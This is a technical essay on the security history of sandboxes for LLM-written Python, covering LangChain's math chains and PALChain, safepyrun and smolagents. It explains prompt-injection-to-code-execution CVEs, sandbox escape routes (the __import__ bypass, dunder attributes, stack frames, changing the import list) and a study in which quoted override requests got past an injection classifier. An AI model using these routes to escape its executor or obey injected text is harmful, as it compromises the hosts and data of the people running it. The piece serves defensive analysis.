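Fixes also take time to reach users. Ubuntu did not patch the two 2023 flaws in its older releases until March 2025 (*USN-7355-1*, 2025). In November 2026, Debian's *Information on source package restrictedpython* still listed five of the six vulnerabilities as open in its bookworm release and the two newest as open in its successor, trixie.

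RestrictedPython shows that steady maintenance can keep a restricted executor usable for two decades, longer than pysandbox lasted. It is much weaker evidence that such an executor can hold off attackers, who need only find a gap before the maintainers do. A participant in the 2016 discussion, in *Challenge*, objected to the idea that repeated breaking and patching eventually produces a secure environment: "this is not how security works".

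Zope relies both on the guards and on limiting who can edit the code they restrict. When the Zope project released its fix for the formatting flaw, it judged the risk to be limited because normally only administrators can add or edit that code. An agent exposed to prompt injection lacks this second protection, because an attacker can influence the code it writes.

### safepyrun and the clumsy collaborator

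The AI company Answer.AI used RestrictedPython to run model-written code in the package safepyrun. The package runs the code in the user's Python process, where the code can use the user's data and libraries. An earlier description, *safepyrun*, explains that the guards checked each function against an allow list before the code could call it. The list covered much of the standard library, and users could add functions of their own.

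According to that description, RestrictedPython will not stop a determined attacker, but a language model is a "well-meaning but occasionally clumsy collaborator" rather than an attacker. The aim was therefore to make accidental damage very unlikely, such as damage from an unnecessary clean-up step that the model invents.

Safepyrun has since changed its mechanism. Its listing on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still named RestrictedPython in April 2026, but *safepyrun 0.2.11* (Howard, 2026) describes a version built on audit hooks. CPython calls these functions when a program does something sensitive, such as opening a file or starting another program, and safepyrun raises an error if the operation is not permitted. By default the model's code can write only to the current directory and the temporary directory, and it cannot use the network or start programs except through functions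 that the user has approved. A check on the AST also stops the code from defining functions or classes and from calling `exec`, `eval` or `compile`.

Audit hooks avoid one weakness of the guards because they respond to the sensitive operation itself, whichever Python feature led to it. But CPython's developers did not design them to contain hostile code, and *PEP 578*, the proposal that introduced them, states, "This is not sandboxing". A warning quoted in *Built-in security subsystem*, a discussion on Python's forum, says that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks installed from within Python.

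Howard states that safepyrun does not protect against a determined adversary. Code run in it can still read any file that the user's account can read. This may be acceptable if the model only makes mistakes, but under prompt injection the model could read a private file and pass its contents to an approved function that has network access.

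## LangChain's maths chains: three evaluators, each able to run code

pysandbox and RestrictedPython were at least designed to restrict code. LangChain's chains for mathematics relied on functions that were not. A chain, in LangChain's terms, is a fixed sequence of steps around a call to a language model. LLMMathChain has the model write out a calculation and passes the text to an evaluator, a function that returns its value. LangChain first used Python's exec as the evaluator, then the numerical library numexpr. A later chain for algebra, LLMSymbolicMathChain, used the library SymPy. All three evaluators could run arbitrary Python.

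### From question to answer

LangChain's *LLMMathChain* uses the question "What is 551368 divided by 82" as an example. With numexpr as the evaluator, the chain answers it in four steps:

1. The chain puts the question into a prompt that asks the model to translate it into a mathematical expression.
2. The model replies with `551368 / 82` inside a marked block of text.
3. The chain extracts the contents of the block and passes them to the evaluator.
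4. The evaluator returns 6724.0, and the chain gives the user "Answer: 6724.0".

LangChain's algebra chain handles replies in the same way. It stops the model where it would otherwise start writing the result, so the model cannot invent one. If the reply contains an answer but no marked block, the chain passes on the model's own answer without calculating anything.

None of these steps checks that the block contains arithmetic, so anyone who can influence the model's reply can choose the text the evaluator receives.

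### The first evaluator: exec

In the earliest version, the model wrote a whole Python program. The chain's own code was "heavily borrowed" from a script on Replit, a website where programmers write and share code, according to LangChain's *llm_math*. A sample prompt in LangChain's *LLM Math* begins, "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math." When a user asked for 13 to the power of 0.3432, the model wrote two lines that imported Python's math module and printed the result, about 2.41. The chain ran them with exec and returned the printed number.

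The chain applied no filter, and even this harmless answer contained an import statement. An attacker could ask for a program that read the host's files. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), published on 5 April, describes the flaw as prompt injection that leads to arbitrary code execution in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. The record links to two issues in LangChain's public tracker where users had discussed the danger. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. In February 2025 the agency recorded no known exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected system.

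### The second evaluator: numexpr

LangChain replaced exec with numexpr's `evaluate` function, so the model wrote a single expression, apparently limited to mathematics, instead of a program. LangChain also passed numexpr an empty dictionary of global variables, with a comment that this restricted access to them, and a dictionary of local variables containing only pi and e.

But numexpr was built for speed. Suppose `a` and `b` are arrays of millions of numbers. To compute `3*a + 4*b`, NumPy, Python's standard array library, calculates and stores all of `3*a`, does the same for `4*b`, and then adds the two. Moving these intermediate arrays through memory can take longer than the arithmetic. numexpr takes the whole expression as text and works through the arrays in small blocks, which is faster and needs less memory.

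Numexpr works out which operations the text contains by calling eval on it with placeholders instead of the arrays. The placeholders record each operation, and numexpr builds its own tree from the record. This was a reasonable shortcut in the late 2000s, when David Cooke wrote the library and Python's own tools for working with syntax trees were still new. The people who supplied the expressions were programmers who could already run any Python code on the same machine, so there was no reason to protect numexpr against them.

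Robert McLeod, who later maintained numexpr, wrote that in his opinion the library was never intended for parsing user input. He had repeatedly tried to discourage people from using it on single numbers, which ordinary Python handles more efficiently. LLMMathChain used it on single numbers, so the chain took on the risk of eval without benefiting from numexpr's speed.

In July 2023, corgeman (2023) asked the project to document the danger in *Warn that evaluate() should not be used on user input*. The report included an expression that followed the object graph to run an operating-system command. The expression started from a literal value and needed no variables, so LangChain's two dictionaries would not have stopped it. *CVE-2023-39631* (INCIBE, 2023), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 1 September, lists LangChain 0.0.245 as affected and gives a score of 9.8.

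Security databases also flagged numexpr, which one user in corgeman's thread thought was unfair. The user argued that the vulnerability was LangChain's, because any application that exposes eval to strangers is vulnerable, whether it calls eval directly or through a library. This is right about numexpr's purpose, but corgeman knew of no place where the documentation mentioned eval, and several programmers in the thread were surprised to learn that numexpr used it. LangChain's developers could have learned this from the source code or from an issue that had been open in numexpr's tracker since 2018.

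GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched version and numexpr as an optional dependency. The maths chain cannot calculate without numexpr, so leaving it out protects only people who do not use the chain, and everyone else's safety depended on numexpr itself.

### The checks that numexpr added

McLeod added a filter in version 2.8.5, released in August 2023, that searches the text for forbidden patterns before eval runs. According to NumExpr's announcement, the filter rejected double underscores, colons, semicolons, and access to attributes other than the real and imaginary parts of a number. It also rejected opening square brackets. These rules exclude much of what an attacker would want, including dunder attributes, lambdas and indexing.

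The filter's first version looked only at the first letter after a dot, so it let through any attribute that began with "r" or "i". Another user soon pointed out that Python treats certain Unicode letters in names as their plain equivalents, while the filter did not. The user suggested allowing only the two permitted attributes by name instead of listing forbidden characters.

The filter also rejected legitimate calculations. The data-analysis library pandas passes expressions to numexpr and converts column names such as "Mass (kg)" into variable names that contain double underscores, so queries on those columns stopped working. *ANN: NumExpr 2.8.6 Released* (McLeod, 2023) announced a version meant to fix this and the rejection of numbers in scientific notation, but 2.8.6 still failed on 4.0e-9. According to its release notes, NumExpr loosened the rules for both in 2.8.7, added a fix for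 simple complex numbers in 2.8.8 and made further corrections to the filter in 2.9.0.

Since 2.8.6, users have been able to switch the filter off. McLeod left it on by default to alert people who did not know their programs used numexpr.

The developer of asteval, a different expression evaluator, objected to the whole approach because any home-made check on Python text is correct only if it agrees exactly with Python's own parser, which programmers can use instead. McLeod did not really disagree. He had written a parser based on Python's AST for an unfinished version 3.0 of numexpr, but he maintained the project in his spare time and could not fit the new parser into the old code. He still thought the filter worked, and wrote that he found it very hard to see a way around it.

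A text search is more likely to block escapes here than in a general executor, because arithmetic needs little of Python's punctuation and numexpr can ban most of the rest. Even so, it took several releases to stop the filter from rejecting ordinary numbers.

### The third evaluator: SymPy

On 5 October 2023, five weeks after the numexpr CVE, LangChain added LLMSymbolicMathChain to its package of experimental features. It was meant for problems whose answers are formulas. In LangChain's *LLM Symbolic Math*, a user asks for the derivative of sin(x)·exp(x) and receives exp(x)·sin(x) + exp(x)·cos(x). SymPy, a Python library for algebra and calculus, does the calculation, and its `sympify` function turns text into a symbolic expression.

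SymPy's *Parsing input* describes how the library's parser does this. One function converts the text into Python code, for example by turning an unknown name such as `x` into an algebraic symbol, and a second function evaluates that code by calling eval. SymPy's documentation for `sympify` warns that the function uses eval and is unsuitable for unsanitised input. In May 2013, the Stack Overflow user Krastanov commented in *We know Python's eval() is evil* that it was misguided to suggest `sympify` as a safer substitute for eval, since the two are basically the same for security.

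LangChain had less excuse than with numexpr, because the warning was in the function's own documentation and the project had just dealt with the same mistake. OSV's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024), published on 19 September, lists versions 0.1.17 through 0.3.0 of the experimental package as affected. The score is again 9.8.

LangChain responded with a setting called `allow_dangerous_requests`. It has no default, so the chain won't start until the developer sets it. If it is True, the chain still calls `sympify`, which LangChain tells developers never to allow in production. If it is False, which LangChain recommends, the chain calls another SymPy function, `parse_expr`, with a table of 33 permitted functions and constants, such as `sin`, `sqrt` and `pi`. LangChain describes this mode as allowing only predefined symbolic operations.

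The code does not achieve this. `parse_expr` also relies on eval, and it takes a local and a global dictionary of names. LangChain passes its table as the local dictionary and leaves the global one at its default, which, according to SymPy, contains everything that SymPy exports. The table therefore adds names without removing any. Differentiation and integration are missing from the table but remain available from the global dictionary. Python's ordinary built-ins also remain available, because nothing replaces them. Choosing False does not make the chain safe for untrusted questions.

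### A parser that accepts only arithmetic

Given `551368 / 82`, eval, numexpr and SymPy all produce 6724. Testing such a function on arithmetic will not reveal that it can also run any other Python expression. A developer has to read the documentation or the code to find out how it handles other input.

An arithmetic-only parser avoids the problem because it never runs the text as Python. It uses Python's parser to obtain the AST, then walks through the tree and does the calculation itself:

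```python
import ast, operator

OPERATORS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
             ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def calculate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATORS:
        apply = OPERATORS[type(node.op)]
        return apply(calculate(node.left), calculate(node.right))
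    raise ValueError("not arithmetic")

answer = calculate(ast.parse("551368 / 82", mode="eval").body)
```

The tree for this expression has a division at the top and two numbers below it. The function looks up division in its table, evaluates both sides and divides the first by the second. An attribute, a function call or a variable produces a different kind of node, which the function rejects. This is a strict allow list, since the code can only do arithmetic on plain numbers.

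lib5c, a package for analysing genome data, takes this approach with a table of seven operators. One of them is exponentiation, so a host still needs limits on time and memory. *Accurate and safe LLM numerical calculations using Interpreter and LLMTool* (2024) gives the same advice for an evaluator in the Wolfram Language that returns only numbers.

Such a parser has no square roots, variables or arrays, and it cannot solve an equation or run a calculation in several steps. The question about Olivia's bagels fits into one expression, `23 - 5 * 3`, but the model has to combine the steps itself. Developers can add some of the missing features safely. Debian's *parsemath.py*, from a scientific package, also accepts a fixed list of mathematical functions and three constants. PrairieLearn's *sympy utils*, part of a platform for online homework and exams, checks students' answers against an allow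 list of AST nodes before SymPy evaluates them. This keeps symbolic algebra, but the text still reaches an evaluator that can run code, so the check must not let any unsafe input through.

The risk returns as an evaluator accepts more of the Python language. asteval provides `open` by default, so an untrusted user can read files. simpleeval, another small evaluator, needed a fix for an escape through generators and their stack frames, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. RestrictedPython had the same weakness in 2023.

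### What LangChain recommends in 2026

LLMMathChain still ships in langchain-classic, the package for LangChain's older components. LangChain deprecated it in version 0.2.13 and first planned to remove it in 1.0, but now plans to remove it in 2.0.0. LangChain advises developers to use its `create_agent` function to build an agent with a calculator tool instead.

LangChain's sample replacement asks the model for a tool call, so the expression arrives as an argument instead of inside a block of text. The calculator then passes it to numexpr, with the same empty dictionary as before. Numexpr still passes the text to eval, but only after its filter has checked it. Anyone who copies the sample therefore needs a recent version of numexpr with the filter left on.

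Developers can also write their own calculator, and some will use eval. Agents4Science's *Minimal Agent Example*, a tutorial for LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents, defines a calculator as a single call to eval with the built-ins emptied. In *Turning String into Numerical Equation*, Bajo (2005) defended a similar calculator against the criticism that it offered "only notional security". He believed it was totally safe because replacing the built-ins put the interpreter into the restricted mode that had once supported rexec. Python 3 has no such mode, so the tutorial's calculator lacks even that protection. Python's documentation has included a warning about this only since March 2026, after StanFromIreland (2026) proposed the change in *Warn that overriding \_\_builtins\_\_ for eval is not a security mechanism*.

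## LangChain's PALChain: four rounds of checks and bypasses

LLMMathChain suits calculations that fit into a single expression. For problems with several steps, LangChain developed PALChain, which applies the 2022 PAL method, in which the model writes a short Python program and the host runs it. At first, PALChain ran nearly anything the model wrote. LangChain then added a check on the program's AST. Researchers bypassed the check twice, and LangChain extended it each time. Eventually, LangChain required developers to state in their own code that they accept the danger.

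### From word problem to program

One of LangChain's test questions concerns three pet owners. Jan has three times as many pets as Marcia, and Marcia has two more than Cindy. Suppose Cindy has four pets and a user asks how many the three have altogether. PALChain puts the question into a prompt, and the model replies with a function:

```python
def solution():
    cindy = 4
    marcia = cindy + 2
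    jan = marcia * 3
    return cindy + marcia + jan
```

According to LangChain's published source code, the chain parses this reply into an AST and checks that the program defines a function named `solution`, contains no import statements and does not use certain forbidden names. It then adds a line that prints the function's result, runs the program and returns the printed output, which here is 28. By default, the program has ten seconds to finish.

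A second prompt handles questions about collections of coloured objects, such as booklets and sunglasses on a desk. For these questions, the program stores its result in a variable named `answer`.

The pets program needs only assignments, arithmetic and a return statement, but PALChain accepts far more of Python. Developers can limit what the program can use by supplying their own tables of names. PALChain supplies none by default, so the program can use Python's ordinary built-ins.

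### What each check covered

The table gives the date of each CVE record, what PALChain checked at that point, and how LangChain responded.

| Published | CVE | What PALChain checked | What it missed | What LangChain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2023 | CVE-2023-36258, CVE-2023-36188, CVE-2023-36095 | Nothing effective | Any harmful program | An AST check for import statements and calls to four functions |
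| October 2023 | CVE-2023-44467 | Import statements and the four function names | The built-in `__import__` | A fifth function name |
| February 2024 | CVE-2024-27444 | Import statements and the five function names | Dunder attributes | A deny list of attributes |
| June 2024 | CVE-2024-38459 | Import statements, function names and attributes | Whether the developer had agreed to run model-written code | A setting that developers must switch on |

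The three CVEs in the first row largely describe the same flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023), dated 3 July, rates the severity at 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36188* (2023), published three days later, has the same score but lists a much older release, 0.0.64. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023), from August, lists both of the chain's prompts as affected. The security company Snyk notes the overlap in *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023) and advises upgrading to version 0.0.236, whereas GitLab lists 0.0.247 as the fix for the first CVE.

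LangChain's first check rejected import statements anywhere in the program. It also rejected calls to four functions, which the LangChain source code from this period lists as `system`, `exec`, `execfile` and `eval`. Only `exec` and `eval` were built-ins that a program could call directly. Python 3 has no `execfile`, and `system` belongs to the `os` module, which the program was not supposed to be able to import.

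Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that the check did not cover `__import__`, the built-in function that import statements call. A program can call this function directly with a module's name as a string. The AST then contains a function call and no import statement, so neither part of the check applied. The researchers told LangChain on 1 September 2023, and LangChain put a warning on the package's public listing the next day.

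OSV's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), dated 9 October, describes the flaw as a bypass of the earlier fix and lists LangChain 0.0.306 as the corrected version. LangChain added `__import__` to the forbidden calls. This blocked the bypass the researchers had reported, but the check still ignored attributes unless they were part of a call to a forbidden function.

The next record, GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024), lists eight attributes that PALChain did not prohibit, including `__subclasses__` and `__globals__`. Several of them let a program traverse the object graph, as Batchelder had described twelve years earlier. LangChain responded with a second deny list, which rejects a program if a listed attribute appears anywhere in it. In the log message, recorded in its *Commit Graph*, LangChain wrote that the change will "block some ways" of triggering the bug.

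The word "some" was accurate, because the check still forbade only five function names in June 2024. The latest code also forbids `compile`, which Stinner had blocked in pysandbox in 2013. Its list of forbidden attributes now has nine entries, the eight from the CVE plus `__code__`, which gives access to a function's compiled code.

Users also had trouble working out whether they had the fixes. By the time of the October 2023 record, PALChain was in a separate package, langchain-experimental, which had its own version numbers, but the record's description used the version numbers of the main package. For the experimental package, Safety's *langchain_experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via PALChain* (2023) lists 0.0.24 as the fix, while GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) says there is no solution yet.

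The confusion continued with the next flaw, which LangChain fixed in version 0.0.52 of the experimental package. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) marks every version of that package before 0.1.8 as vulnerable, but 0.1.8 is a version number from the main package. A scanner that relied on this entry would have kept reporting the flaw in releases that contained the fix.

### Names in the tree, objects at run time

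LangChain could have made both lists longer from the start, but the method has a deeper problem. An AST records the names in a program, while Python decides which object a name refers to only when the program runs. This harmless program adds up the pets:

```python
combine = sum
total = combine([4, 6, 18])
```

Suppose a developer tried to forbid `sum` by searching the tree for calls to a function with that name. The search would find nothing, because the only call in the tree is to `combine`. At runtime, the first line makes `combine` refer to the built-in `sum`, and the second line calls it.

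A better checker could follow a simple assignment like this one. But a program can also pick a function from a list, get it from another function, or choose it based on a condition. The choice may depend on values set only when the program runs, and no checker can work out in advance which function will be chosen in every program.

Matching names also blocks harmless programs. If the model wrote a helper function called `system` to solve a system of equations and then called it, PALChain would reject the program because that name is on the deny list.

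A check before the program runs can still be sound if it permits so little of Python that no name can lead to anything dangerous. The arithmetic parser in the previous section works this way, and it could run the pets program if variables and a single function were added. Programs for questions about collections of objects would also need lists, loops and some built-ins, and each addition would need its own review. Another approach is to check objects while the program runs, as RestrictedPython does with its guards and smolagents does with its own interpreter.

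### A separate package and a warning

LangChain also moved the code and changed what it told developers. In July 2023 it announced a plan to move every component with a CVE, along with other chains and agents that ran model-written Python or database commands, into langchain-experimental. In the public discussion of the plan, LangChain listed removing CVEs from the main package as a benefit. LangChain co-founder Harrison Chase carried out the first part of the move in *remove CVEs* (Chase, 2023), where he promised "Zero changes to functionality".

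The company gave users about a week to migrate before it removed the old copies. LangChain (2023) then announced the package in a post titled "Goodbye CVEs, Hello `langchain_experimental`". It acknowledged that a model can produce harmful output by mistake or because of prompt injection. It argued that separating the risky components would make the main package more dependable and speed up experimental work.

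A month later, Gruevski (2023), in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, described sandboxing Python as a well-known and very hard problem and said that LangChain's own checks were no replacement for it. A proper sandbox has to sit outside the Python process that runs the package, and setting one up "must therefore be the responsibility of the user". In the notice added to PALChain, LangChain warns that the guardrails will not deter sophisticated attackers and that nobody should use the chain on untrusted input. LangChain published the notice three days before Palo Alto Networks reported the first bypass.

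LangChain applied the same reasoning to its data agents. Its pandas agent, for example, answers questions about a table by having the model write Python and run it in a REPL, a tool that executes whatever code it receives. In October 2023 LangChain deprecated the main package's copies of this agent, its REPL tools and several similar agents, and directed users to the experimental package. LangChain's stated reason was that this code is safe only with appropriate sandboxing. Yurtsev (2023), in *Deprecate PythonRepl tools and Pandas/Xorbits/Spark DataFrame/Python/CSV agents*, linked the change to CVE-2023-39659.

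Until June 2024 a developer could still create one of these agents without seeing any of the warnings. Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* then added an `allow_dangerous_code` setting to PALChain and to the agents for the data tools pandas, Spark and Xorbits. The setting is off by default, and unless the developer sets it to True, LangChain raises an error explaining the danger instead of creating the chain or agent.

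The public catalogue treats the earlier lack of this setting as a vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) describes it as access to a Python REPL "without an opt-in step" and attributes it to an incomplete fix for the dunder-attribute flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) includes a score of 7.8 from CISA, which assumed an attacker would need local access and some user action. Version 0.0.61 of the experimental package counts as fixed because it requires developers to opt in, but PALChain can run the same programs as before once they do.

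### Who should carry the risk

There is a good argument that LangChain allocated responsibility honestly. A library's maintainers cannot know whether the questions will come from a researcher working through school maths problems or from anonymous visitors to a website. The developer who deploys the library does know, and also controls the account, the network and any container around the process. Gruevski's technical point is also sound, because a filter inside the process cannot replace isolation outside it. A clear warning also avoids the false sense of security that van Rossum feared when he considered patching rexec.

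The opt-in is more visible than a notice in the documentation because developers have to write "allow dangerous code" into their own program, where a colleague reviewing it can see the phrase and ask what isolates the process.

Neither the July 2023 move nor the opt-in limits what an attacker can do once the chain is running. The move took the CVEs off the main package's record but left the code unchanged. The opt-in requires developers to confirm that they understand the danger, but it doesn't provide a sandbox or check for one. Developers who copy an example with the setting already on may never read the notice. The people whose data is at risk, such as users of a website built on the chain, have no say in whether the developer opts in.

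LangChain later published its own sandbox as a separate package, langchain-sandbox. It ran Python code in an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, a portable code format, rather than in the host's interpreter. The company archived the package in January 2026 and now recommends running code through a sandbox service or the model provider.

On balance, LangChain was right about where the protection had to come from, and its notices are unusually frank. It would have had a stronger case for how it divided responsibility if PALChain had used an isolated environment by default and required the opt-in only for running code directly on the host. Instead, the easiest way to get the chain working was to run code directly on the host, which was dangerous.

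### A detector in front of the chain

Developers who keep PALChain can try to stop harmful requests before the model writes any code. The experimental package includes a tool for this, HuggingFaceInjectionIdentifier, which uses a classifier to estimate whether text is a prompt injection.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested the two together. They instructed an agent not to access a particular configuration file, gave it PALChain, and set the classifier to block any request that it labelled as an injection. They then ran four requests five times each:

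- A request to read a permitted file. The classifier correctly labelled it safe.
- A plain request for the forbidden file. The classifier labelled this safe too, but the agent never read the file.
- A request that told the agent to disregard any rule against reading files and claimed that this one contained nothing sensitive. The classifier put the likelihood of an injection at zero, and the agent read the file in four of the five runs.
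- A request to ignore all earlier instructions and send the file to an outside address. The classifier put the likelihood of an injection at 92% and blocked it.

Five runs per request are far too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, and the researchers tried only one persuasive wording. Still, the runs show that a reassuring tone could get a request past both the classifier and the agent's instructions. The classifier caught the request that used the stock phrasing of an injection attack, but attackers have good reason to avoid that phrasing.

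Neither of PALChain's deny lists contains `open`, so a program can read a file without bypassing the check. The four rounds of fixes targeted code that runs commands or imports modules, but an attacker who wants a credential may only need to read the file that holds it.

Qiao and colleagues call arbitrary code execution inherently dangerous, but suggest that more accurate classifiers could change how people use tools such as PALChain. Better classifiers would make attacks harder, but they would still be applied to the wording of a request before the program exists, and an attacker could keep rephrasing until one version got through. The study tested only requests typed directly to the PALChain agent, while in many deployed agents the harmful text could arrive in a document or web page.

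### PALChain in 2026

PALChain is no longer part of LangChain's supported code. LangChain's package for older components, langchain-classic, contains only a stub that raises an error when a program tries to load the chain. The error message, reproduced in Supermodel's *_load_pal_chain()*, describes PALChain as "not appropriate for production usage due to security concerns". LangChain's documentation for the chain, *pal_chain*, states that it is vulnerable to arbitrary code execution.

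The working version remains in langchain-experimental, which LangChain is also retiring. LangChain announces this on the package's listing, which still offers version 0.4.2 for download. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, LangChain archived the code repository after a last change on 22 May 2026. LangChain no longer maintains PALChain's deny list. In mid-June, Ecosyste.ms counted about 2.5 million downloads of the package over the previous month and 51 other packages that depended on it. The number of people running PALChain is probably far smaller, because automated systems account for many downloads of this kind and the package contains much else.

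## smolagents: an interpreter that checks each operation

PALChain's check examined the names in a program before Python ran it. Hugging Face's smolagents uses a restricted executor, LocalPythonExecutor, that carries out the model's program itself, one operation at a time, and never passes it to exec. It can therefore check the actual objects that the program uses, which stops many programs that PALChain would have let through. Researchers have still escaped from it several times, and Hugging Face now tells developers not to treat it as a security boundary.

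### One program, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent how many $3 bagels Olivia can buy with her $23. The model might reply:

```python
import math
money = 23
bagels = math.floor(money / 3)
print(bagels)
```

LocalPythonExecutor uses Python's own parser to turn this text into an AST with four statements. It then works through the tree, much like the arithmetic parser that could replace LLMMathChain's evaluator, but it handles most of the Python language. The executor has a separate function for each kind of node. For example, `evaluate_name` looks up a variable, `evaluate_attribute` fetches an attribute, and `evaluate_call` calls a function.

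The bagel program runs as follows:

1. For the import statement, the executor confirms that `math` is on its allow list, imports the module and stores it in a table of variables.
2. It stores 23 in the same table under the name `money`.
3. For the third line, it finds the `math` module and fetches `floor` from it. It looks up `money`, divides by 3 to get about 7.67, calls `floor` on the result and stores 7 under `bagels`.
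4. It captures the printed 7 so that the framework can show it to the model.

### What the executor refuses

According to NCC Group, a program can import 11 modules by default, most of them for mathematics, text, dates and data structures. Developers can add others. If the program tries to import the operating-system module `os`, the executor stops with an error that lists the permitted modules.

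The executor also blocks calls to functions that are not on its allow list, even harmless ones. In February 2025, a developer reported in the Hugging Face forum thread *I'm trying to run this piece of code that i have found* that the executor would not run a function their own program defined for sending commands to Siri.

An earlier Hugging Face interpreter of the same kind was stricter and rejected even method calls, so a program could not use a list's `count` method to count the 1s in it. In the forum thread *Agents Notebook*, a user posted a short workaround that fetched any method by name and called it, without checking which method it was. Model-written programs use methods constantly, so Hugging Face had to permit them in some form, and each operation it permitted needed its own check.

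Other limits guard against runaway programs. In Hugging Face's examples, the executor interrupts an endless loop after a million iterations. By version 1.25.0, it also had a default time limit of 30 seconds and a cap on the length of printed output. The time limit matters because counting operations doesn't catch a single very slow one, such as raising a huge number to a huge power.

### Objects instead of names

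PALChain would have missed a forbidden function if the program had first given it another name, as in the example where `combine` referred to the built-in `sum`. LocalPythonExecutor avoids this problem because it looks up `combine` before calling it and can compare the function itself with a list of forbidden functions.

However, the objects in the executor's table are ordinary CPython objects. The number 23 has a class, and that class leads into the object graph. The `floor` function is compiled C code, which CPython runs from start to finish while the executor waits for the result. This is harmless for `floor`, but some functions call other functions. Python's `map`, for example, applies a function to every item in a list:

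```python
sizes = list(map(len, ["plain", "sesame"]))
```

The executor handles the calls to `map` and `list` because both appear in the tree. CPython makes the two calls to `len` directly, and the executor receives only the finished list, `[5, 6]`.

Python also calls some methods implicitly, for example when it adds two objects, converts an object to text or enters a `with` block. An interpreter with its own value types could control what happens in these cases. LocalPythonExecutor uses CPython's values, so its developers have to find every place where CPython, or a helper function inside the executor, performs an operation on the program's behalf.

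### The first addition: checking returned values

The first version of the executor relied on its import list, its cap on operations and its refusal of undefined operations. A program could still import a permitted module, such as Python's random-number module, and follow a reference from it to a forbidden one.

In early 2025 Hugging Face responded by making the interpreter check the value that each evaluation returned. It allowed numbers, strings and lists but blocked modules and functions that run commands, execute code or manage files. After this change, a program that tried to reach `os` through the random-number module received the error "Forbidden access to module: os".

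Hugging Face listed blocking unauthorised file and network access among the benefits. In the same announcement, it warned that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe" and recommended a container or remote machine for production use.

### CVE-2025-5120: the calls inside an expression

The `map` example illustrates a gap in the new check. According to Miggo, a security company that analysed the patch, the check validated only the final result of a whole expression. A call in the middle of the expression could return something forbidden without being detected, as long as the final result was harmless, such as a list.

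The executor made this worse by giving programs powerful built-ins in their original form, including `getattr`, which fetches an attribute by name. If CPython called `getattr` from inside `map`, the program could obtain a module that the executor would not have returned directly, and use it to run commands on the host.

Hugging Face replaced the old check with a wrapper around the dangerous functions. A program that uses `getattr` now gets a version that checks its result on every call, whether the executor or CPython makes the call. Version 1.17.0 included the fix, and the CVE record followed on 27 July 2025.

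The researcher who reported the flaw, superboy-zjc, received $250 through huntr, a platform that pays for reports of vulnerabilities in AI software. This was the standard payment for a high-severity flaw in smolagents, compared with $500 for a critical one. huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* page also lists several reports that earned nothing. One, dated 23 May 2025, describes escapes from version 1.13.0 and is rated critical, but huntr closed it as "informative". In July, huntr closed two more reports of escapes as duplicates. More people had therefore found escapes by that summer than the single CVE suggests.

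### CVE-2025-9959: dunder methods

Wrapping `getattr` protected only one way of fetching an attribute by name. Python objects also have dunder methods that do this, which the executor did not fully check. Natan Nehorai, a researcher at the software company JFrog, found that a program could define a harmless function, call these methods on it, and follow the object graph to a class that starts other programs.

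Batchelder had described this route in 2012, and LangChain had tried to block it in PALChain early in 2024. Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025), published on 8 August, lists versions 0.0.1 to 1.20.0 as affected. JFrog followed on 3 September with *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025), noting that an attacker needs prompt injection to make the agent write the harmful code and advising developers not to use the local executor at all.

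Hugging Face's fix, in version 1.21.0, blocks calls to all dunder methods except the one that sets up a new object and the two that convert an object to text. This is a better design than PALChain's list of nine forbidden attributes because it also blocks dunder methods that the developers didn't think of. When it announced the release, Hugging Face again warned that the executor was not fully isolated and that untrusted code should run in a remote one.

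### CVE-2026-4963: methods that Python calls by itself

The fix covered dunder methods that a program calls explicitly and dunder attributes that it reads in the usual way. Some of Python's syntax reaches the same methods and attributes by other means. Consider two harmless lines:

```python
with order:
    bagel.price += 1
```

Python calls one dunder method of the object, here `order`, at the start of a `with` block and another at the end, which lets the object open and close a file, for example. The second line reads the attribute `price`, adds 1 and writes the result back. Neither line contains an explicit call, and the executor handles each with a different function from those it uses for ordinary calls and attributes.

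In March 2026 a researcher using the name Eric-z reported to VulDB, a vulnerability database, that these other functions lacked the checks. There were three routes:

- **Augmented assignment**, the `+=` in the example. The executor used its own helper functions to read the old value and write the new one. According to VulDB's *HuggingFace smolagents 1.25.0.dev0 CWE-693*, these went straight to Python's own functions for reading and setting attributes, so they accepted dunder attributes that `evaluate_attribute` would have rejected.
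- **With-statements.** The executor called the object's two methods directly and bypassed the check in `evaluate_call`, as a second report to VulDB explains.
- **Conversion to text.** Hugging Face had left these methods on the allow list because ordinary programs use them. But a program can define its own class, and then the model writes the body of the method. Eric-z (2026), in *HuggingFace smolagents 1.25.0.dev0 CWE-693*, called this the simplest of the three, since it needed only eight lines of natural-looking Python.

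VulDB treated the reports as one flaw and published CVE-2026-4963 on 27 March. The record describes it as an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-9959.

The reports on with-statements and text conversion share a further step. The method's code reaches a stack frame through a generator, finds the executor's variables there, and adds a forbidden module to the list of permitted imports. An ordinary import statement then succeeds. Code had already escaped from pysandbox in 2013 and RestrictedPython in 2023 through stack frames. Changing the import list resembles the flaw Jacobs reported in rexec in 2002, where the restrictions depended on an object that the restricted code could modify.

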